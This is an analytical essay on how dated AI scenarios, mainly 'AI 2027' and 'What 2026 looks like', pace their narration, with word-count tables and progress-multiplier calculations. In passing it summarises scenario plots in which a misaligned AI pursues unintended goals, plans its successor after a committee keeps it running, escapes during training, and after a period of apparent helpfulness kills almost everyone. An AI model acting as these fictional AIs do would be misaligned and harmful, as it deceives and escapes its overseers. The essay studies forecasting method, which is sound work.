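# Time Steps, Narrative Compression and Stopping Points in Dated AI Scenarios

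## Dated AI scenarios and their authors' choices about time

A dated AI scenario is a story about a possible future of artificial intelligence, organized by date. Researchers write these scenarios to test whether a forecast still looks plausible once they fill in the events, and to give critics specific claims to dispute. The best-known examples come from the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and from the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit he founded after leaving OpenAI in 2024.

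Dated AI scenarios can cover very different lengths of time under a single heading. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021) covers a whole year under "2024". Companies stop building bigger models and tinker with the ones they have, enthusiasm for chatbots fades, the United States and China use export controls and tariffs in a fight over chips, and political campaigns use AI to improve their propaganda. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives a single month, "March 2027", its own heading. In that month a fictional company, OpenBrain, makes two major algorithmic breakthroughs, builds a new AI system on them, and ends up running 200,000 copies of an AI programmer that is as good as the best human and much faster.

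This difference comes partly from the authors' forecast. They expect AI research to speed up sharply once AI does much of the work, so they expect more to happen in a month of 2027 than in a month of 2024. But the difference is also a storytelling choice, since a writer could fit the events of March 2027 into one line of a chapter on that year, or spread 2024 over twelve chapters. Anyone who reads these scenarios to judge how fast AI will progress has to separate the forecast from the storytelling, and they can't do that from the headings alone.

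### The two scenarios

Kokotajlo posted "What 2026 Looks Like" on the forum LessWrong on 6 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, while he worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research nonprofit. The story runs from 2022 to 2026, with one chapter per year. Chatbots arrive as an amusing novelty, the hype peaks in 2023 and then fades, and in 2025 an AI learns to play the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. The same technique produces useful AI assistants in 2026. By then, AI-driven censorship and propaganda have split the internet into ideological territories. Kokotajlo told Patel in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that he had meant to go further but deleted the chapter on 2027 before posting.

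In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) goes back over the essay with Kokotajlo. Its broad technical path had held up well, including the shift from making models bigger to making them run longer before they answer. The chip fight came in 2022, two years earlier than predicted. The essay also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, which did not happen, and a wave of propaganda that mostly failed to appear, though Kokotajlo is less sure that the propaganda prediction was wrong than he is about the other misses.

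"AI 2027", by Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean, came out on 3 April 2025. It starts in mid-2025 and reaches 2030. A company called OpenBrain builds AIs that speed up its own research, China steals one of them, and in 2027 an intelligence explosion begins, in which AI improves AI and capability climbs very fast. Staff then find signs that their newest system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from the ones they tried to give it. From there the story splits into two endings, which Lifland summarised for Filan (2026) in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. In the "race" ending, the company presses on, robots and factories build more of themselves in an industrial explosion from 2028, and in 2030 the AIs kill almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which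 happens to work. The podcast 80,000 Hours estimated that about a million people visited the website in its first few weeks.

A third scenario from the same group, "AI 2040", appeared in July 2026 and calls for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its central storyline, Plan A, is a proposal rather than a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox (2026) point out, so its dates serve a different purpose from those in the other two scenarios.

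### Some terms

*Superintelligence* is AI that is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it cannot draft a contract or plan an experiment. As a rough threshold, *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) requires that in every field, the gap between the AI and the best human professional be twice the gap between that professional and the median one.

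*Takeoff* is the transition from AI that automates coding or AI research to superintelligence, and takeoff speed refers to how long this takes. In *AI 2027*, an AI that can do the job of the best human coder exists by March 2027 and superintelligence exists by December, so takeoff lasts nine months.

The *progress multiplier* is how many times faster algorithmic progress runs with AI help than without it. Algorithmic progress means better training methods, as opposed to more computing power. If a company does in one week what would otherwise take a week and a half, its multiplier is 1.5. By June 2027 in the story, the multiplier is 10, and OpenBrain makes about a year of algorithmic progress every month. Total progress speeds up only about five times, because the authors attribute roughly half of normal AI progress to growth in computing power, which continues at its usual rate.

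A *singularity* is a point at which greater-than-human intelligence makes the future unpredictable to us. Similarly, a club player facing the world chess champion can predict the result with some confidence but cannot predict the moves. *AI 2027* uses much the same comparison for its later chapters, which continue the scenario even though its writers had to guess the strategy of AIs more capable than themselves.

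### How a scenario differs from a forecast

Alongside the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland published a forecast that gives probabilities for when superintelligence will arrive. They assume that the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and that computing power for training stays fixed. Their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, and their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to some time after 2100. In the story, it arrives in December 2027. A story's author has to choose one date, so the text doesn't show how wide the uncertainty is.

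A story also contains hundreds of claims where a forecast contains one, so the story as a whole is almost certainly false. Kokotajlo conceded this to Collier but defended writing scenarios as a complement to ordinary forecasting. When he forces himself to write a possibility out in full, he sometimes finds plot holes he cannot fix, and sometimes finds that each step of a crazy-sounding story makes sense. "AI 2027" includes details that its team thought unlikely. Lifland recalled to Filan that the team gave perhaps a 10 or 20% probability to the particular goals the scenario's AIs end up with, but the story needed some goal, and any specific one would have been improbable.

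A scenario's dates can also stop matching what its authors believe. In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median date for the intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept the story in 2027 because that was still his most likely year, and because it "would be annoying to change". Lifland similarly told Filan that making takeoff twice as fast or slow would have meant a lot of rewriting. Other members of the team had later medians, and Alexander suggests reading the scenario as an 80th-percentile fast scenario.

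The forecasts have kept changing since. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's earlier model had. In spring 2026, the project reported that Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The chapter headings have not changed, so they are rather weak evidence of what their author thinks now. They also did not quite match the lead author's view when they were published.

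### Forward writing

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo complains that most stories start from an ending and arrange events to reach it, while real events unfold from past to future and aren't arranged to prove a point. He proposes writing forward instead: write a history of 2022, condition on it, write a history of 2023, and so on. Conditioning on a chapter means treating everything in it as settled, including the parts the author had to make up, and then asking what would happen next.

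Kokotajlo wrote the essay for a group workshop. *Vignettes workshop* (Kokotajlo, 2021) asked participants to write future histories and then criticize the implausible parts of one another's, for instance by asking whether the US government would really stand by at that point. He judged his own trajectory against others and knew of none as detailed that seemed clearly more plausible to him. He still expected the real world to diverge from it quickly.

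The probability of a whole story is the probability of its first chapter, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each of five chapters has an even chance of being roughly right given the ones before it, the full story has about a 3% chance, even if every chapter is the author's best guess. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page describes a role-playing exercise in which participants act out the arrival of advanced AI. The exercise starts in April 2027 in the story because the team regards that as the last moment that feels anywhere near a robust prediction.

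"AI 2027" uses the same method with far more labour. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started over, and they repeated this many times. Lifland made the first version in early 2024, more than a year before publication. Alexander told Patel that the scenario was still a giant spreadsheet when he first read it. He later turned it into prose.

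The authors say they weren't aiming at any particular ending. That seems true of the outcome, at least in the first branch, but less true of the date. Lifland told Filan that the story's overall timeline matched Kokotajlo's median when they began, and that the takeoff forecast informed the spacing of the milestones, so the team had a fair idea of when the explosion was due before they wrote the events leading up to it. Alexander gave Patel storytelling reasons for the month-by-month treatment, saying it supplied the "transitional fossils" between today's chatbots and far more capable AI and made the result "feel earned". Redrafting blurs the method further, because writers begin each new draft knowing how the last one ended.

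The slowdown ending openly departs from pure forward writing. The authors assumed success and looked for the most likely route to it from the same branching point. They also tried for a while to write a version with a longer pause, which would have left humanity less dependent on luck, but gave up because they could not make the geopolitics believable. They dropped an ending they wanted, which is some evidence that the question of what would happen next did constrain them.

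### Time step, compression and stopping point

Anyone writing a dated scenario must decide how much calendar time each heading covers (the *time step*), what to tell briefly or leave out (the *compression*), and where to stop (the *stopping point*). All three can change without changing the underlying forecast.

A hypothetical forecaster expects AI to automate coding in January 2030, automate AI research in January 2031 and reach superintelligence in January 2032. Her first draft has chapters of about equal length for 2030, 2031 and 2032. She could revise it in three ways and still describe the same two-year takeoff. She could change the time step by splitting 2031 into twelve monthly chapters, with the same events on the same dates. She could keep the yearly headings and change the compression by cutting 2030 to a sentence about steady gains in office software and expanding 2031 to ten pages.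 Or she could move the stopping point to December 2031, a month before superintelligence.

In a margin note to the early 2026 chapter of AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that they expect OpenBrain to release models more often than every eight months but leave most releases out for brevity. A reader who counted the releases in the text would therefore underestimate the release rate they forecast.

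The time step can also affect which events an author includes, a problem Lifland raised with Filan. Suppose a wild event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. An author who writes month by month and always picks the likelier outcome will leave it out every time. But the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or about 52%, so an author who covers those two years in a single chapter and follows the same rule will include it. Always picking the likelier outcome over short steps therefore makes the story too calm. Lifland's team knew this and tried to correct for it, but he thinks they probably should have included more strange events.

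## How to measure the pace of a scenario

A scenario's headings show its time step but not how heavily the author has compressed the events under them. To measure that compression, a reader has to compare the calendar time in the story with the amount of text that covers it. Literary scholars were doing this with novels decades before anyone wrote dated AI scenarios, and their method applies to scenarios with little change.

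### Narrating time and narrated time

In the 1940s the German scholar Günther Müller distinguished *narrating time*, the time it takes to tell a story, from *narrated time*, the time that passes inside it. Without its boxes and footnotes, the race version of *AI 2027* has a narrating time of about 40 minutes, at a reading speed of 250 words a minute, and a narrated time of more than five and a half years. According to *Time*, a handbook article on narratology (the study of how stories work), Müller saw no basic difference between measuring narrating time in minutes and in printed pages.

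The French theorist Gérard Genette took up Müller's procedure in *Narrative Discourse* (1972). He preferred counting pages to timing minutes because a book, unlike a film, has no normal speed, so the time it takes to read depends on the reader as well as the text. He defined the speed of a narrative as the relation between the duration of the story and the length of the text. In Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*, he found that about 140 pages near the start cover some ten years of childhood, while 150 pages at the end cover a party of two or three hours.

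Genette thought that a narrative with constant speed could exist only as a laboratory experiment, so an uneven pace is no sign that a scenario's author is trying to mislead readers. The useful measurements are where the author slowed down and by how much.

### Step, pace and event density

"The story slows down in 2027" could mean that the headings get closer together, that each month gets more words, or that more happens in each month. All three can be true at once, but each has its own measure.

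If S is the time step in months and W is the number of words under the heading, then

narrative pace = 1000 × S ÷ W (months per thousand words).

If E is the number of events the author tells under the heading, then

event density = E ÷ S (events per month).

The "February 2027" chapter of *AI 2027*, for example, has a step of one month and a length of 361 words, so its pace is 2.8 months per thousand words. It describes about ten events, including OpenBrain's demonstration of its new system to the government, China's theft of that system and a failed American cyberattack in retaliation, so its event density is about ten per month.

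A high pace means that the narration moves quickly through the calendar. This is easy to get backwards, because the narration is slowest in the autumn of 2027, when OpenBrain's algorithmic research runs about 50 times faster than it would without AI.

### Scene, summary, ellipsis and pause

Pace measured by the chapter is an average, and very different kinds of telling can produce the same average. Genette reduced these kinds of telling to four, according to how narrative time (NT, meaning the length of the text) compares with story time (ST).

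In a *scene*, NT = ST by convention. The telling takes roughly as long as the events, usually because the text is dialogue. *AI 2027* has hardly any scenes. The closest comes at the end of November 2027, when OpenBrain's leadership asks the President why they should stop while they are winning, and he nods. But the question is attributed to the whole leadership team, so it presumably summarizes a longer conversation.

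In a *summary*, NT < ST, and almost all of the scenario is summary. It covers the negotiations that end the arms race between the United States and China in 2029 in the phrase "after much AI-assisted debate". By contrast, Genette thought that summary takes up a fairly small part of most novels, where it mainly links one scene to the next.

Müller had already noticed that authors contract time in several ways. They can skip a span, move through it in large strides, as in Caesar's "I came, I saw, I conquered", or tell a repeated action once, as in "he rode out daily". The June 2027 chapter relies heavily on this last method, as when OpenBrain's researchers go to bed every night and wake up to another week's worth of progress.

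In an *ellipsis*, NT = 0 while the story moves on. After the AIs kill almost everyone in mid-2030, the text jumps to 2035, by which time the AIs have turned trillions of tons of planetary material into satellites around the sun. The 2028 chapter has a milder case, since it opens mid-year and then fills in the missing six months with a few sentences.

*AI 2027* leaves out some model releases for brevity, which creates a different sort of gap. The text still covers the months in question, so the omission lowers the event density but doesn't change the pace. A footnote mentions the omission, so readers can allow for it, but most omissions in a scenario are not noted.

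In a *pause*, ST = 0 while the text continues. The scenario's explanatory boxes are mostly pauses. One box in the March 2027 chapter explains why the authors expect a superhuman coder at about that date, using data on the length of coding tasks that AIs could handle from 2019 onward, and it is still March when the box ends. Calling the boxes pauses is slightly loose, since Genette reserved the term for certain kinds of description and did not regard an author's commentary as strictly narrative. The PDF edition moves the boxes to appendices, so its readers can read the whole story without interruption.

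Some boxes contain story, however, and any rule that leaves out boxes will lose it. The box in February 2027 spends roughly 240 words on how Chinese agents copy the AI in fragments from about 25 servers. The operation takes less than two hours, which works out to about eight hours of story per thousand words, about eighty times slower than the slowest chapter. A box in June 2027 reports OpenBrain's decision not to start new giant training runs.

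### The word counts

The word counts below cover the running prose under each dated heading. They exclude introductions, headings, charts, boxes, footnotes and the bracketed notes that Kokotajlo added to his 2021 essay after posting it. A hyphenated word counts as one. For *AI 2027*, the counts use the race ending, which begins after the first 541 words of the October 2027 chapter. It is sometimes unclear where a box ends and the story resumes, so the counts for a few chapters could be off by a paragraph.

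AI 2027 doesn't define "mid 2025" or "late 2026", so the table counts each heading of this kind as four months, which makes the story start in May 2025. The table also ends the 2030 chapter in December 2030 and leaves out the jump to 2035.

*What 2026 looks like* keeps to one-year steps throughout:

| Heading | Span (months) | Words | Pace (months per 1,000 words) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2022 | 12 | 285 | 42.1 |
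| 2023 | 12 | 327 | 36.7 |
| 2024 | 12 | 1,069 | 11.2 |
| 2025 | 12 | 650 | 18.5 |
| 2026 | 12 | 1,911 | 6.3 |
| Whole story | 60 | 4,242 | 14.1 |

*AI 2027* goes from steps of about four months to monthly steps, and then to yearly ones:

| Heading | Span (months) | Words | Pace (months per 1,000 words) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Mid 2025 | 4 | 222 | 18.0 |
| Late 2025 | 4 | 761 | 5.3 |
| Early 2026 | 4 | 265 | 15.1 |
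| Mid 2026 | 4 | 449 | 8.9 |
| Late 2026 | 4 | 214 | 18.7 |
| January 2027 | 1 | 407 | 2.5 |
| February 2027 | 1 | 361 | 2.8 |
| March 2027 | 1 | 294 | 3.4 |
| April 2027 | 1 | 505 | 2.0 |
| May 2027 | 1 | 336 | 3.0 |
| June 2027 | 1 | 211 | 4.7 |
| July 2027 | 1 | 389 | 2.6 |
| August 2027 | 1 | 946 | 1.1 |
| September 2027 | 1 | 862 | 1.2 |
| October 2027 | 1 | 1,063 | 0.9 |
| November 2027 | 1 | 651 | 1.5 |
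| December 2027 | 1 | 528 | 1.9 |
| 2028 | 12 | 618 | 19.4 |
| 2029 | 12 | 454 | 26.4 |
| 2030 | 12 | 338 | 35.5 |
| Whole story | 68 | 9,874 | 6.9 |

The year 2027 takes up 12 of the 68 months (18%) and 6,553 of the 9,874 words (66%). Months in 2027 get 546 words on average and months in other years get 59, so the narration is about nine times slower in 2027 than in the rest of the story. August, September and October account for 29% of the text. Putting the boxes back would probably increase 2027's share of the words, since most of them are in the 2027 chapters. One box, on how the AIs' goals change during training, is longer than the September chapter it interrupts.

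The choice of four months for the vague headings hardly affects this. If "mid 2025" began a month earlier or later, 2027's share of the calendar would still be between 17% and 18%. The end date of the last chapter matters more. Extending the story to January 2035 would cut 2027's share to about 10% and raise the final chapter's pace from 35.5 to nearly 180 months per thousand words.

### Where step and pace come apart

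Both scenarios slow down as they approach the events their authors care most about, but in different ways. *What 2026 looks like* keeps a constant one-year step, but its chapters get longer, though not steadily. The 2026 chapter has almost seven times as many words as the 2022 chapter, and it takes up 45% of the text while covering 20% of the time. The headings don't show this slowdown because they mark five equal steps.

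In *AI 2027*, the pace changes mainly because the time step changes. Chapters average 382 words up to the end of 2026, 546 words in 2027 and 470 words after that. The step varies much more. It shrinks to a quarter of its length, as *AI 2027* predicts that AI research will speed up, and then grows twelvefold when the scenario returns to whole years in 2028. As a result, the narration moves about ten times faster in the 2028 chapter than in December 2027.

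The step is still a poor guide to the pace of any one chapter. "Late 2025" covers four months and "June 2027" covers one, yet their paces are nearly the same, at 5.3 and 4.7 months per thousand words. The "Late 2025" chapter is long because it introduces OpenBrain and explains how companies train AI models, which has little to do with those particular months. "June 2027" has 211 words, the fewest of any month that year.

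June looks thin partly because the count excludes its box on OpenBrain's workforce of AIs. The box has about 290 words, more than the rest of the chapter, and some of it is clearly story. Including it brings June to about 500 words and a pace of 2.0, which is ordinary for that year. June is the clearest example of how much a chapter's pace can depend on what the count excludes.

The contrast is starker between the two scenarios. Kokotajlo's chapter on 2024 has 1,069 words and the other scenario's chapter on October 2027 has 1,063, so the first covers twelve times as much time in almost the same number of words.

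The text under a dated heading sometimes covers other dates. The 2026 chapter of *What 2026 looks like*, for example, looks back over several years to explain how chatbots came to talk about their feelings. Genette had a related problem with Proust, whose chapter divisions often didn't match the breaks in the story's time, so Genette drew his own divisions. Dated headings mostly make this unnecessary, but the pace figures are still approximate.

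### Counting events

Pace alone can't tell a reader whether a chapter is slow because a lot happens in it or because the author lingers. Event density can help, because

narrative pace = 1000 ÷ (event density × words per event).

To use this, a reader needs a rule for what counts as an event. A reasonable one is to count each change that the text presents as happening once within the heading's span, and to leave out habits, moods, plans and standing conditions. For three chapters of *AI 2027* this gives roughly the following:

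| Heading | Events told | Events per month | Words per event |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| February 2027 | 10 | 10 | 36 |
| October 2027 | 12 | 12 | 89 |
| 2029 | 5 | 0.4 | 91 |

October's narration is about three times slower than February's, mostly because each event gets more words. October has only slightly more events. The text sets out the arguments on both sides before a committee votes 6–4 to keep using a suspect AI, and then follows the AI's plans for its successor. The 2029 chapter gives each event as many words as October does, but its pace is much higher because it covers so few events per month.

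These counts are imprecise, and another reader could easily get eight or fourteen for February. Events also have no natural size. A staffer's memo in February counts as one, and so does the 2029 agreement in which two superpowers end their arms buildup. Combining the small events or splitting the agreement into its stages would narrow the gap between the two chapters.

Event density can also miss progress altogether. The main text of June 2027 contains almost no events under the rule above, because nearly all of it describes how people at OpenBrain now spend their days. Yet the progress multiplier is 10, so a great deal is changing. A low density may mean that little happened, or that the author described much change as a routine. Pace is the more reliable measure for comparing scenarios, because two people who agree on a counting rule will get nearly the same number.

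All of these figures use the human calendar, the obvious choice because the headings use it, but pace can also be measured in the time the AIs experience. By September 2027, OpenBrain's AIs think so fast that a year passes every week inside their virtual corporation, and the month lasts more than four years for them. Measured in AI time, the September chapter covers about 60 months per thousand words, which is over three times faster than the mid-2025 chapter, although it is more than fifteen times slower than that chapter on the human calendar. By the middle of 2028, another century has passed for the AIs, and the text covers it in one sentence.

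## Why steps shrink as AI research speeds up

Most of the acceleration in *AI 2027* comes from OpenBrain using its fast-thinking AIs to design better AIs. As Lifland explained to Filan, more capable AIs do research faster, and faster research produces more capable AIs. An author who expects this loop has a good reason to shorten the time step, since a month in late 2027 would contain much more research than a month in early 2026. The scenario gives enough numbers to calculate how much more, and how far the steps would have to shrink to keep up.

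### The multipliers

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's coding assistants raise the progress multiplier to 1.5 in early 2026. By January 2027, the latest version of the same AI could double the pace of algorithmic progress, and its successor triples it. The multiplier then reaches 4 in March, 10 in June, 25 in August and about 50 in September, more than thirty times its level roughly a year and a half earlier.

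The time step shrinks only once during this climb, from four months to one in January 2027, when the authors' forecasting method also changes. For 2025 and 2026, they relied heavily on extending trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores in straight lines. From 2027, they bent the trends upward to allow for AI's own contribution to research, which they consider much harder to predict. The monthly headings therefore begin when that contribution starts to matter. It may not be why the authors chose them, though, since Alexander gave Patel storytelling reasons for the monthly treatment.

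### Milestones that come closer together

Kokotajlo and Lifland divide takeoff into four milestones. The first is the *superhuman coder*, which matches the best human coder but is faster and cheap to run. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do all of the best human researcher's job, including choosing which experiments to run. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is far better at that job than any human. Its lead over the superhuman AI researcher is twice as large as the superhuman AI researcher's lead over a typical researcher at the company. *Superintelligence* is far better than any human at every cognitive task.

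They first estimated how long human researchers would need to get from each milestone to the next without AI help or more computing hardware. Then they estimated how much AI would speed up the work.

| Milestone | Date in the story | Multiplier in the forecast | Time humans alone would need to reach the next milestone |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
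| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | 2,000 | – |

The forecast's multiplier for March is 5, slightly higher than the story's 4. Each gap would take humans about five times as long as the one before, but in the story the gaps shrink from five months to three months to one month.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the multiplier rises from *a* at one milestone to *b* at the next, growing by the same percentage with each unit of progress. If humans alone would need *P* years to cross the gap, the calendar time is

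T = P × (1/a − 1/b) ÷ ln(b/a).

The first gap takes 4 × (1/5 − 1/25) ÷ ln 5, or about 0.40 years (just under five months). The second takes about 0.30 years and the third about 0.16, which match the medians from Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Their median for the first gap is lower, at 0.3 years, partly because they allow a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.

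The gaps shrink because the multiplier grows faster than the work. Between the second gap and the third, the work grows fivefold while the starting multiplier grows tenfold. If a superintelligent AI researcher had a multiplier of 100 instead of 250, and nothing else changed, the three gaps would last about 4.8, 4.9 and 3.6 months. Takeoff would still take only a little over a year, but the milestones would hardly get closer together, so an author would have much less reason to shorten the steps.

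The multipliers are educated guesses. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that superhuman coders make the coding part of research about 100 times faster. Research as a whole speeds up less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. They listed ways abundant coding labour would ease those limits. For example, a company could temporarily concentrate its chips on its most promising project, for a gain of 1.5 to 3 times. The combined gain came to 5.8 times, and they settled on a multiplier of 5.

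The same itemized method gave a multiplier of 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, which they rejected as too high. They preferred two estimates that rely on surveys, of 26 and 24. The estimate of 26 starts by assuming that every researcher is 30 times faster. Each researcher then has only a thirtieth as much computing power per hour of thought, which cuts the gain to about 7. The gain is then adjusted up for having more researchers, all as good as the best, and down because near-identical AIs may share blind spots.

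Some of the evidence for these adjustments is thin, including a Slack poll of six AI safety researchers and a survey of eight friends who work or have worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The estimates of 26 and 24 both use the same adjustment for researcher quality, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgment. But even if the multipliers were well below theirs, the steps would fall far behind the research.

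### How much progress fits under a heading

The amount of algorithmic progress in a chapter is the length of the step times the multiplier:

progress per step = step length × multiplier.

The unit is a month of ordinary progress, which is what OpenBrain would achieve in a month without AI help. The last column of the table shows how long each step would have to be to contain six months of ordinary progress, as the early 2026 chapter does.

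| Heading | Step (months) | Multiplier | Progress in the step (months) | Step containing 6 months of progress |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Early 2026 | 4 | 1.5 | 6 | 4 months |
| January 2027 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 months |
| March 2027 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 6 weeks |
| June 2027 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 18 days |
| August 2027 | 1 | 25 | 25 | 7 days |
| September 2027 | 1 | 50 | 50 | under 4 days |

At first, the chapters shorten faster than they need to in order to keep the amount of progress in each one constant. The January 2027 chapter contains half as much progress as the early 2026 chapter, because it covers a quarter as much time while the multiplier has only doubled. At some point between March and June, the multiplier passes 6, and a one-month chapter again contains about six months of progress. After that, the progress per chapter grows quickly. September 2027 would need eight chapters to keep each one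 at about six months of progress.

The forecast's multipliers for the last two milestones would make the steps impractically short. At a multiplier of 250, six months of progress takes about 18 hours. At 2,000, it takes about two hours, so a scenario with one chapter per step would have eleven chapters for a single day in December.

The story gives multipliers for only some months, but assuming smooth growth between them gives a reasonable estimate for the rest. By this estimate, the first nine months of 2027 contain about ten years of ordinary algorithmic progress, two-fifths of it in September alone. All of 2026 contains one and a half to two years' worth.

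The narration therefore slows down relative to the calendar while speeding up relative to the research. Between the January and September 2027 chapters, the calendar time covered per thousand words falls from 2.5 months to 1.2, while the algorithmic progress covered rises from about 7 months to 58. The September chapter compresses the research about eight times more than the January one, even though it is twice as long.

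The same problem affects any span of time mentioned in the story. In August, DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, is two months behind OpenBrain. In early 2026, a two-month lead would have equaled three months of ordinary algorithmic progress. At OpenBrain's speed in June and July, it equals roughly two years of that progress.

### Why fifty months of progress is less than it sounds

The multiplier applies only to progress in algorithms, while computing power keeps growing at its usual rate. If each normally contributes half of total progress and the two contributions add up, a multiplier of *m* makes total progress (*m* + 1) ÷ 2 times as fast as normal. A multiplier of 10 gives 5.5, which the authors round to 5, and a multiplier of 50 gives about 25.

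This correction reduces the mismatch but doesn't remove it. The early 2026 chapter covers five months of total progress, and the September 2027 chapter covers about 25. For the chapters to cover equal total progress, the September steps would have to last about six days instead of under four.

Diminishing returns matter more. The multiplier only compares the pace of research with and without AI help, and easy improvements eventually run out in both cases. *AI 2027* gives an example with a multiplier of 100. Suppose ordinary research has been halving the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, every year. The cost would then halve every 3.65 days. But if human researchers would have hit diminishing returns and physical limits after five to ten years, the AIs would hit them after 18 to 37 days.

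In that example, one monthly heading could cover nearly the whole burst, from the first breakthrough to the plateau. The next month could be fairly uneventful even if the multiplier stayed at 100, because 100 times a very slow rate of progress may still be slow. An author who kept shortening the steps could therefore end up with chapters in which little improved.

*AI 2027* gets near this point in September, when OpenBrain is making a year of algorithmic progress every week and is about to reach the limits of its current kind of AI. The acceleration continues because the AIs come to understand their own circuits well enough to rebuild themselves on a different design, which OpenBrain deploys in November. If that design had taken another year to find, there would have been much less AI research to describe under the monthly headings.

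Kokotajlo and Lifland allow for diminishing returns when they estimate how long humans would need. For the gap between the superhuman and the superintelligent AI researcher, they assume that each doubling of all the research ever done improves the AIs' research ability by the same factor. They count ten years of research up to an AI as good as a typical OpenBrain researcher and five more to a superhuman one, so the total grows by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as large on this scale, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5², or 2.25, from 15 years to almost 34. The difference is the 19 years in the table.

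The milestones therefore come closer together in the forecast even though improvements get steadily harder to find. This happens only if AI's help grows fast enough to outweigh that difficulty. If good ideas run out sooner, or if experiments limit researchers more than the surveys suggest, the acceleration would level off earlier.

### Human decisions take days or months

If Kokotajlo and colleagues had written eight chapters for September 2027, they would have struggled to fill them with human activity. Even October, which includes the leak, the public backlash and the committee vote, has only about twelve events. Splitting it into steps of under four days would leave one or two events per chapter.

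Most of what people do in the 2027 chapters takes weeks or months. In May, the US government gives everyone working on OpenBrain's models two months to get security clearances. In July, outside evaluators get a week to test a new model before the public can use it. In September, safety researchers hold a series of meetings about whether to shut down the newest AI. Congress gets involved only after a memo leaks in October, and it issues subpoenas. The government then sets up a committee to oversee the company, and the committee must hear both sides before it votes.

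Diplomacy is even slower. In August, American diplomats consider what an AI arms control treaty might look like, and Chinese approaches to them produce no agreement. In November, China's leader offers major concessions in exchange for a pause. Three months is a short time for negotiations between rival powers, but in that time OpenBrain goes from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one.

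The AI Futures Project expects major governments to start considering extreme moves after April 2027 in the story, so the fastest research happens in the same months as the most important political decisions. This helps explain why the August chapter, which is nearly all about Washington and Beijing, is the second longest of the year. If an author described the research in steps of a few days, the politicians would not yet have acted in most of those chapters.

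*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, explains why this mismatch matters. If everything in history sped up equally, the same events would happen in the same order, only sooner, and a scenario writer could change only the dates in a slow story. But human thought, learning and conversation are hard to speed up, and many institutions have fixed schedules. Speeding up technology therefore has much the same effect as slowing people down. To picture a century of technological change compressed into a decade, the paper suggests imagining that the change takes its normal hundred years but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

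They also imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis at ten times its real speed, so that it lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would probably have been quite different and much riskier. At 50 times the real speed, the crisis would last about six hours. OpenBrain's multiplier of 50 applies to AI algorithms and not to world events, so this isn't a prediction about the autumn of 2027. But it illustrates how little time people would have to deliberate while the AIs make a large advance.

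MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to be a significant help in making decisions faster, but they still think human brains and institutional schedules would limit the pace of good decisions. People also remain part of the research for a while. In June 2027, when the multiplier is already 10, OpenBrain's research would slow by half without its human staff.

Physical processes set some limits too. A footnote in the PDF edition of AI 2027 puts the training time for OpenBrain's September model at around three weeks, even though the run uses a large share of the company's chips. Another footnote says OpenBrain protects an earlier model from theft by closing many of the high-speed internet connections out of its data centres, so that a thief would need more than three months to copy the model. With steps of under four days, the training run would span about six chapters and the theft about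 25.

### Stories with finer steps

Steps can still be shorter than a month. Laws, clearances and treaties usually take longer than that, but people can act within days in an emergency. In Robot Insurgency, a crisis exercise run by the American research organization RAND, participants play officials who advise the President after a massive cyberattack that the government is struggling to trace. The second turn is set about a week after the first. A step that short works because everyone is responding to the same emergency, whereas *AI 2027* has to follow a company, two governments and the public through an entire year.

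Stories that follow the AI more closely than the people around it can use even shorter time steps. Gwern Branwen's short story "It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World" (2022) is about an AI that escapes during a training run, and the decisive events take hours or days. The AI can act without a committee's approval, so human schedules do little to slow the plot.

Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) is closer to *AI 2027* in subject and time span, and the AI Futures Project lists it among the alternative scenarios good enough to earn its $2,500 prize. But its sections have titles instead of dates, so it has no regular time step. Clymer could spend a whole section on one night and then skip several months.

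## Why steps stay long or lengthen again

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the next three headings are 2028, 2029 and 2030. The steps grow to a year even though AI research is now faster than at any earlier point in the story. If they followed the speed of research, they would be down to hours. Over these longer steps, the AIs spend more than two years being helpful before they kill almost everyone.

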